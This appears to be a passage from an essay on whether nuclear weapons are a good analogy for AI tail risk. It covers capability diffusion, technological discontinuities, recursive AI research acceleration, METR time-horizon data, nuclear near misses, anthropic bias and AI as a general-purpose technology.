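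Nuclear policy may have other lessons for this small group. Governments could track advanced chips and inspect the largest data centres, much as inspectors account for uranium and visit enrichment plants. Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on standards bodies like the one that oversees international civil aviation. Their approach suits systems that thousands of organisations already use, but seems less suited to a secret model in one company's data centre.

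Misuse of models that are some months old resembles the case of wide diffusion, and we can learn much less about it from nuclear history. No inspector can count the copies, and their holders range from food delivery companies to criminals. Klyman and Piliero therefore recommend agreements about how states behave. Their example is the 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, which did not reduce either country's ability to carry out such attacks. Such a pledge may influence governments, but it would do little to restrain a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

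A capability can pass from a few companies to the public within months. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release, partly because of its skill at breaking into computers. About five months later, according to the House committee chairs, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. Barry's broader measure gives a slightly longer delay. By either measure, defenders had months to prepare for wide access to the capability, whereas the United States had four years before another country tested an atomic bomb.

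The US government could try to lengthen the delay. According to Mozilla, American politicians debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not have applied to the Chinese developers who make the best open-weight models, and it would have come too late for models already in circulation. South Africa could dismantle its six nuclear bombs, but a company that withdraws an open-weight model cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded.

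## A sudden jump or gradual growth

By 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the power of TNT, and the best of 1960 at 5 million times. A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured capability far above its previous trend. Another common reason for rejecting the nuclear analogy is that AI systems have improved quickly but have not made a jump on this scale. One problem with this objection is that the number of people a war could kill did not jump in 1945.

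### Seven thousand years of progress

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, measures discontinuities in years. Its researchers work out how long the old trend would have taken to produce a new advance, then subtract the years that actually passed. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and has now reached 800. The old trend would have needed 100 years to add 200, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

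AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) assumes that the power of explosives grew exponentially. The best explosives roughly tripled in power per kilogram between about the year 800, when gunpowder was new, and 1942, doubling about every 720 years. At that rate, the jump to nuclear weapons, from just under twice the power of TNT to 4,500 times, would have taken a little over 11 doublings, or about 8,000 years. The paper's estimate, based on more exact data, is about 7,000 years. Assuming linear growth or leaving out gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years.

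Few technologies have advanced this suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The list came from a search for sudden advances, so it can't show how often they occur.

The jump was in explosive power per kilogram, but power per dollar did not clearly improve at first. In 2014 money, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The same energy from an atomic bomb cost about $16,800 in 1946, or $111,000 including a share of the Manhattan Project's costs. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, and the comparison favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive material. Energy from nuclear weapons later became much cheaper. The weapons the United States planned in 2013 work out to about $400 a ton, and Nielsen's figure for the B83 bomb is equivalent to about $8 a ton.

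### How fast the worst case rose

| Measure | Before the atomic bomb | Afterwards | How sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per kilogram, compared with TNT | Less than 2 | 4,500 in 1945; 5 million in 1960 | A huge jump, then another thousandfold rise in 15 years |
| Cost of energy equal to a ton of TNT | About $10,500 | About $16,800 in 1946, without development costs | No clear early gain |
| Deaths from one air raid | About 100,000 (Tokyo) | 70,000 at once, 140,000 within five months (Hiroshima) | Little change |
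| Aircraft needed to drop the bombs | A fleet | One | A jump |
| Deaths possible in one war | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions or more by the late 1960s | About 20 years |

The worst case, in the last row, grew over two decades because the danger to the whole world depended on thermonuclear weapons, long-range missiles and thousands of warheads. There was no single year in which war became unsurvivable. The American stockpile grew from 6 warheads in 1945 to 20,434 in 1960, doubling about every 15 months.

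Twenty years is still very fast by historical standards, and measuring this rise in years of earlier progress would probably show a large discontinuity too. But it gave governments time to found the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and ban most nuclear tests in 1963, although they did not stop the build-up. The last row of the table is the one that matters for tail risk, but people who say that AI is unlike the bomb because AI is growing gradually are usually comparing it with the first row.

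### The threshold inside a chain reaction

Some people who compare AI to the bomb have another kind of suddenness in mind. Grace points out that Yudkowsky's version of the analogy concerns a single pile of uranium, which changes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material to it. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. After n generations,

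neutrons = starting neutrons × k^n

If k is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 145-fold in 500 generations and about 21,000-fold in 1,000. If k is 0.99, less than 1% of the neutrons are left after 500 generations. With the fast neutrons in a bomb, 500 generations take a few millionths of a second, so a tiny difference in k can determine whether the metal just gets warm or explodes.

This threshold does not explain why nuclear weapons were so much more powerful than earlier ones, since chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions. The jump was large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and engineers had no energy source in between to use. Without a critical mass, people might have built weaker nuclear bombs first, but Grace argues that progress would still have been abrupt. Nobody knew it was important to concentrate fissile uranium until fission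 was discovered in 1938. Even if nuclear bombs had grown steadily stronger from then until 1945, explosives would have gained about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate every year.

AI has no obvious counterpart to the move from chemical to nuclear energy. Grace therefore warns against inferring from the bomb that AI is especially likely to arrive abruptly. But AI may have a counterpart to the threshold in a chain reaction, which would not depend on how quickly anyone invented the technology.

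### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems could do AI research and produce better AI systems, which would then do the research faster. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement*. But people make the easy improvements first, so new ideas get harder to find and each further gain takes more work.

A simple model shows which effect wins. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes d times as much research as the doubling before it. Suppose also that each doubling makes research go g times faster. Then

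time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d/g

Progress speeds up if g is larger than d and slows down if g is smaller. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, a system twice as capable might work twice as fast, so g would be 2. But researchers also need computer chips to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and chips for experiments are about equally important. In that model, doubling the labour without adding chips makes research only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2).

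| Extra research per doubling (d) | Speed-up per doubling (g) | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within four years. In reality, a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would end the acceleration. The middle row has the same d, but the need for experiments turns the acceleration into a slight slowdown. As with k in a uranium pile, a modest change in one number determines the outcome. Nobody has measured d or g nearly as well as physicists could measure the number of neutrons a fission releases, and both may change as the research moves on. Companies also keep buying chips, which speeds up progress whether or not AI does any of the work.

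### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR. Its researchers time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and give the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long the experts take, at which the agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

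Growth has since become faster. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 soon raised the record to about 12 hours, two and a half months after the previous record-holder's release. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

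By AI Impacts' method, the jump from five hours to 12 was a discontinuity of about half a year. At seven months per doubling, it was about nine months of progress, and it took two and a half months. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have put the model only about two years ahead of the trend, compared with 7,000 years for the bomb. This comparison understates how abrupt AI progress can be, because AI improves so much in a year. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as substantial if it is at least ten years, and to be that far ahead of the seven-month trend, a model would have to complete tasks about 145,000 times as long as the trend predicts.

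The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but that a systematic error could have made the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the step from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than the step from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

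More seriously, the tasks may not resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research tasks. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work were growing as fast as METR's, a factor of 33 would be a delay of only a year and a half. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening.

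METR found a similar weakness in models' judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good.

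### Signs of feedback

From August to October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

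The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that several measures began to rise faster in 2024, when companies released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

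If METR is right, the effect on researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, reasons as follows:

1. Capability depends on both better algorithms and more computing power. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. Algorithms depend on both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments have not sped up, labour must have increased by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
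3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold increase in their own work. This agrees with Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's second step depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments are equally important.

A doubled rate of progress also doesn't mean that the feedback has passed its threshold. A uranium pile multiplies neutrons long before it can sustain a chain reaction. With k at 0.5, each neutron added from a source produces an average of half a neutron in the next generation, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the original. With k at 0.99, the total is a hundred. As Fermi's team stacked the first reactor layer by layer in Chicago in 1942, they counted neutrons and used the rising count to predict which layer would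 make it critical. METR's finding is like one of those early counts, but without a theory like Fermi's for calculating how far away the threshold is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that an important part of the loop is still missing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

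This is compatible with METR's estimate. AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply the main ideas. In that case human researchers would eventually become the bottleneck, and g would stop rising. But Epoch AI's test covered only one invention, and models that fail it today may pass it within a year. The test is therefore better evidence about the present than about how long the limit will last.

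### Faster and slower forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give some of the fastest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

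Less than three months earlier, even the most confident of them had put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's report was the main reason for the change, since the forecasters' own model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Continuing the recent rate of improvement also gave a date around the end of 2027, so they did not rely on a runaway process alone. But several of their methods start from METR's estimate, so all of those methods could be wrong if it is too high. Their record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

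The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation to take much longer. Naam's comparison supports this view. If AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks, it is further from replacing researchers than the benchmark results suggest. But even someone who finds the slower view more convincing should give the faster one some weight, because an estimate of tail risk has to include unlikely outcomes.

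### Binary and continuous value

In their AI Frontiers article, Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear weapons have binary strategic value, because a state either has them or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position in international politics. They point to the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a sign of how much the first bomb matters. They argue that AI's value is continuous, like that of electricity or the combustion engine, because it depends on how well the AI performs. They allow one possible exception, a superintelligence that gave its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else, but consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

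This explains well why states want a first bomb. It is less helpful for estimating death tolls, because the worst case also grew gradually, as arsenals did. The worst case with six warheads was far less deadly than the worst case with 31,255.

A continuous improvement in AI could also have abrupt effects. Suppose a project, such as making a dangerous pathogen, has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it would succeed in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. In real projects people can correct some mistakes, and making a pathogen takes laboratory work as well as advice. But someone who watched only the success rate per step would see a small, steady improvement while the project's chance of success rose from under 1% to 90%.

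### Warning without a Hiroshima

Gradual growth gives people more chances to notice a danger and correct it. Developers can study how one model fails before they build a stronger one, and slow adoption may give everyone else time to prepare. How much this helps depends on how quickly people respond. In the two years a government might take to pass and enforce a law, AI's time horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 100-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months.

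It is also hard to agree on when a gradual change has become dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", meaning that AI has roughly doubled the earlier pace. In early November 2026 the company told investors that it might soon reach this point. Cotra thought METR's findings showed it already had. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed. METR also thought it plausible that models from mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Informed people with access to much of the same evidence could not agree on whether AI had already crossed a threshold defined in advance.

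The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 ended any such argument about the atomic bomb, which Admiral Leahy had said would never go off. A technology that develops gradually may never provide such a demonstration before a catastrophe. Each new ability soon becomes familiar, and sceptics can correctly say that the previous one did not cause a disaster. Even Hiroshima showed only that the bomb worked. Scientists still had to calculate how many people an arsenal of thousands of bombs could kill, and they still disagree about the answer.

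## What eighty-one years without nuclear war show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 9 August 1945. Thomas Schelling's Nobel lecture in economics, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), called this a stunning achievement or, if not that, stunning good fortune. People who cite the bomb as a warning about AI often leave out this record of non-use. The worst case may have grown to billions of deaths, but it has never happened. People may be able to repeat this record with AI if it was an achievement, but they can't count on doing so if it was luck.

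### What zero wars can rule out

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance of this is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is then

(1-p)^81

Statisticians conventionally reject a value of p if it gives the actual result less than a 5% chance, which here means any p above about 3.6%.

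| Annual probability | Chance of 81 years without a nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.35% | 75% | 30% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

We can therefore rule out a constant risk of 10% a year, but not one of 1%, which would probably bring a nuclear war within a century. Even the smaller risks in the table are serious. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) reports that the forecaster Nate Silver assumes a risk of about 0.35% a year for a large-scale nuclear war. If such a war killed a billion people, that would mean 3.5 million expected deaths a year, nearly three times the 1.25 million that Baum and colleagues cite for road traffic.

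To get a single estimate instead of a limit, a forecaster needs a starting assumption. Laplace's rule gives 1/83, or 1.2% a year. The Jeffreys prior, the common alternative, gives 0.5/82, or 0.6%.

Forecasters also shouldn't compound these estimates as if they were known risks. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the annual probability as uncertain, so each further year without nuclear war is evidence that the true value is low. Under Laplace's assumption, the chance of 100 more years without a nuclear war is 82/182, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one. Compounding a fixed risk of 1.2% a year would put that chance at 70%.

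Baum and colleagues point out that the risk rises and falls with international tensions, and that the only nuclear attacks took place when one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. The limit of 3.6% therefore applies roughly to the average risk, and a few weeks in 1962 may account for much of the total. The relevant period is shorter for the largest wars. Counting only from 1967, when the American stockpile peaked, raises the limit to about 5%.

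### Two famous near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the crews of American ships and aircraft were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered a launch and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to allow it.

Much of this story comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept group on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes hours underwater in temperatures above 45°C, with men fainting and depth charges exploding beside the hull. Savitsky could not contact Moscow. He shouted that war might already have started and ordered the torpedo prepared, but then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov does not describe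 anyone vetoing a launch.

The National Security Archive (2022) also reports a different account by Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission. In it, the danger came after B-59 surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew low over it with searchlights, firing their guns. Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov avoided the question of nuclear use in his only public account, in 1997. Baum and colleagues also cite a historian's account in which the submarine was never close to firing.

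The other famous case took place shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Both sides were then deploying new missiles in Europe or preparing to (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Soviet satellites indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he did not trust the satellites. Ground-based radar, which was more reliable, also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

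This took courage, but Petrov had no power to launch missiles. At least three command centres stood between him and the Soviet leadership, and Soviet plans called for waiting to launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. If he had confirmed the alarm, his superiors would probably have recognised the mistake or, at worst, put their forces on higher readiness. Nielsen credits Arkhipov and Petrov with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange, which is more than the evidence supports.

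### Fragile peace or working safeguards?

Writing for the London research institute Chatham House in 2014, Patricia Lewis and colleagues concluded from cases like these that the world had been lucky. They argued that individuals had repeatedly prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017) reviewed the close calls in *"On The Brink"—Really?* and, according to Baum and colleagues, found that none since 1945 had nearly led to nuclear war.

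In November 1979, someone mistakenly ran a training tape on an American warning computer, which reported a Soviet attack. More false warnings followed in 1980, some caused by worn-out computer chips. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that such warnings were virtually inevitable, but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control.

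Counting near misses barely changes the estimated risk of nuclear war. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents in the 72 years to 2018 that might have led to nuclear war, or 0.83 a year. None did, so Laplace's rule gives the next incident a 1/62 chance of leading to war. Multiplying the two gives 1.3% a year, about the same as applying the rule to the 72 years directly. If historians found another 60 incidents, the estimate would rise only to about 1.4%, because a longer list raises the estimated rate of incidents but lowers the estimated chance that each one leads to war. Evidence of how close an incident came to war, such as how many safeguards had already failed, could change the estimate.

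Even the people in charge during the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about the risk of war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at up to 1 in 100 (Scouras 2019, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*). If Kennedy was right and the war would have been nuclear, that one crisis added at least 0.4 percentage points to the average annual risk since 1945, but on Bundy's figure it added at most about 0.01.

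Martin Hellman tried to estimate, in stages, the risk that another such crisis would lead to full-scale war. According to Baum and colleagues, he took from history a rate of 0.06 starting events a year and a one-in-three chance that each becomes a crisis. He then assumed a 10–50% chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same chance that this use leads to full-scale war, because there is no history for either stage. Multiplying the stages gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year for this route alone. The method shows where governments could intervene, but most of the uncertainty is in the two stages that nobody has observed. The starting rate is also uncertain, since Hellman counted only three starting events.

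### Histories with nobody left to look back

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that observers will always find that their own species has survived so far, however common fatal disasters are. Someone who treats this survival as ordinary evidence of safety will therefore underestimate the danger.

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, calls this error "anthropic overconfidence" and illustrates it with a simple model. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period, and s the chance that observers survive one. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

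P × s / (1 - P + P × s)

Suppose the probability of a catastrophe, P, is 50%. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, no observer will ever find one in the past. If the probability that observers survive one, s, is 10%, then 9% of the histories that still have observers will include a catastrophe, far below the true 50%. If s is 90%, the figure is 47%, so the bias almost disappears.

Most nuclear wars would leave many survivors. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which one kills everybody, and even under the estimate of more than 5 billion famine deaths, roughly 30% of today's population would survive. If we weight histories by the share of people who survive (s), a disputed step, an s of 30% raises the upper limit on the annual risk from 3.6% to about 5%. The objection thus weakens the evidence from 81 peaceful years only modestly. It applies fully to extinction, including extinction caused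 by AI, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

This bias mostly doesn't affect near misses, because people survive to study them. If the world had survived only by an extraordinary fluke, its history should contain several crises that very nearly ended in war. Lewis and Tertrais disagree about whether it does.

### Predictions of certain war

In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said on the front page of the *New York Times* that thermonuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. The powers built thousands more weapons, and no nuclear war followed.

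In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller (2018) collects similar failed predictions. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell expected the century to end in human extinction, barbarism or world government, unless something quite unforeseeable happened. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving unavoidably towards a strategic nuclear war. Mueller concludes that either we have been the luckiest people in history or the risks were overstated. He thinks they were overstated, because Soviet leaders remembered two world wars and did not want to start a third.

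Snow's estimate was far too high. A 99% chance of nuclear war within ten years means about 37% a year, and at that rate 81 years without one would be almost impossible. Some more recent estimates also look too high. Scouras reports that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the risk of nuclear terrorism against an American or European city at 20% a year. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of no attack by now would have been about 1.4%.

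But Mueller's choice between extreme luck and exaggerated risk leaves out the cases in between. If the risk were 1% a year, the world would have had a roughly even chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. Snow's failed prediction is no evidence against a risk that small.

Moderate forecasts are much harder to refute. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which considers how war could delay AI, collected predictions from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of this within a year at 16%, and another group, Good Judgment, put it at 5%. Russia did not use one. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then have lowered the probability that Samotsvety's forecast was the better one from 50% to 47%.

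Predictions of peace have failed too. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that even the hastiest reader of European history must see that war was steadily declining. Clauset found that even the wider peace since 1945 has not lasted long enough to rule out luck.

Warnings can also help to prevent what they predict. Mueller accepts that a healthy appreciation of the danger led to better nuclear strategy and safety. A warning that didn't come true is therefore weaker evidence that there was never any danger. This doesn't excuse Snow's prediction, however, since governments ignored the remedy he proposed.

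### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record shows that a technology can make the worst case much worse without making it likely in any given year. It also suggests that safety doesn't come by itself. Schelling gives much of the credit for non-use to a taboo that was still weak in the early 1950s. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that "we must manage to remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. In 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them against strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. The Kennedy administration reversed course and spent heavily on conventional forces so that NATO could fight without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear, but it also bought conventional forces for such a war. In 1964 President Johnson described 19 years of restraint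 as something worth preserving. Arms Control Wonk's *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (2019) likewise gives deterrence only part of the credit for this restraint.

The taboo had two advantages that would be hard to reproduce with AI. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they could easily tell a nuclear weapon from any other. Schelling thought this distinction was so important that even a nuclear weapon smaller than the largest conventional bombs had to be treated like any other nuclear weapon. AI has many ordinary uses, so a taboo could cover only particular ones, such as letting an AI system order a missile launch. Governments might have to agree on which uses to prohibit before they have seen a disaster comparable to Hiroshima.

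The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence than the absence of nuclear war. ChatGPT brought AI chatbots to a mass audience in late 2022, so we have only about four years of data. Laplace's rule would give a 17% chance of catastrophe in the fifth year and the Jeffreys prior 10%, but with so few years, both numbers depend almost entirely on their starting assumptions.

More years would help only if the risk stayed roughly the same, and AI systems are changing too fast to assume that. Nielsen says that people who think the nuclear threat is over are "confusing a lacuna for a cessation", and the mistake is easier to make with a technology that is still improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual risk of an AI catastrophe doubled each year and reached 1% in the fourth year. The chance of four safe years would be 98%, and if the doubling continued, the chance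 of a catastrophe in the next five would be 51%. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of four safe years would be 99.6%, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next five would be 0.5%. Because four safe years are almost equally likely in both cases, they are almost no evidence about which case we are in.

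## General-purpose technologies as the rival comparison

AI chatbots have had a mass audience for only about four years, but factories have run on electricity for over a century and on steam for even longer. Anyone who groups AI with these technologies has a much longer and more reassuring record to learn from, in which change came slowly and governments had time to write safety rules. But the industrial economy that grew up around steam and electricity also built the atomic bomb, so the nuclear precedent is still relevant under this comparison.

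### What makes a technology general-purpose

A *general-purpose technology* is one that people use across most of the economy, and whose effects come through many applications. Economists largely agree on three criteria, according to Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*:

- **Wide use.** Many industries use the technology, and for many different purposes. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, so the screw does not qualify.
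- **Continued improvement.** Engineers keep finding ways to improve the technology and adapt it to new tasks.
- **Complementary inventions.** Most of the benefit comes from other things that people invent or change to go with it.

These technologies take a long time to raise productivity because they need complementary inventions. A nineteenth-century factory ran all its machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Industry began using dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

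Historians disagree about which technologies qualify as general-purpose, but steam engines, electricity and computers are on almost every list. Nuclear fission has far fewer uses. In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and that the most important geopolitical use of fission is clearly the bomb. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial or non-weapon military applications, such as software that helps commanders make decisions. AI fits the three criteria for a general-purpose technology well. A 2025 article in the IMF's magazine suggested that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but that its full economic effect will take time.

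Ding and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to war. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telegraphs, radio and a way to fire all of a ship's guns from one trigger. It also made factories more productive, so they could make more weapons. These changes took decades, and countries with strong electrical industries gained most. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that newer general-purpose technologies seem to produce benefits sooner.

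But some of electricity's effects on war came early and suddenly. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army lacked the equipment and training to encrypt its radio messages, so the Germans could read its marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners. Electricity didn't have its full effect on factories until years later. A technology's average effect can therefore arrive slowly while one of its applications decides a battle, and tail risk depends on the extreme applications.

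### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for putting AI in this class is *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They argue that AI will change society over decades, because it has to pass through four stages that move at different speeds:

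1. **Methods.** Researchers develop more capable models. This can happen quickly, and the rest of the argument would hold even if it became much faster.
2. **Products.** Companies turn models into something reliable enough to sell. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing.
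3. **Adoption.** People and companies decide to use the products, and have to change their habits to do so.
4. **Diffusion.** Use spreads through society, which may require new laws, new kinds of training and differently organised companies.

Narayanan's slides on the essay illustrate the first three stages with language models, a code editor built on them, and individuals who use such tools to make simple apps.

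Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behaviour, for example to assess criminals or people applying for insurance. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex systems can fail in ways that testers miss. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a common treatment for sepsis.

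On this view, a catastrophe requires many ordinary defences to fail, from trials on less important work to emergency shutdowns. How much protection this gives depends on whether the defences can fail together. Suppose there are four, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance of something that defeats all of them at once, the total is

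0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^4 = 0.0101

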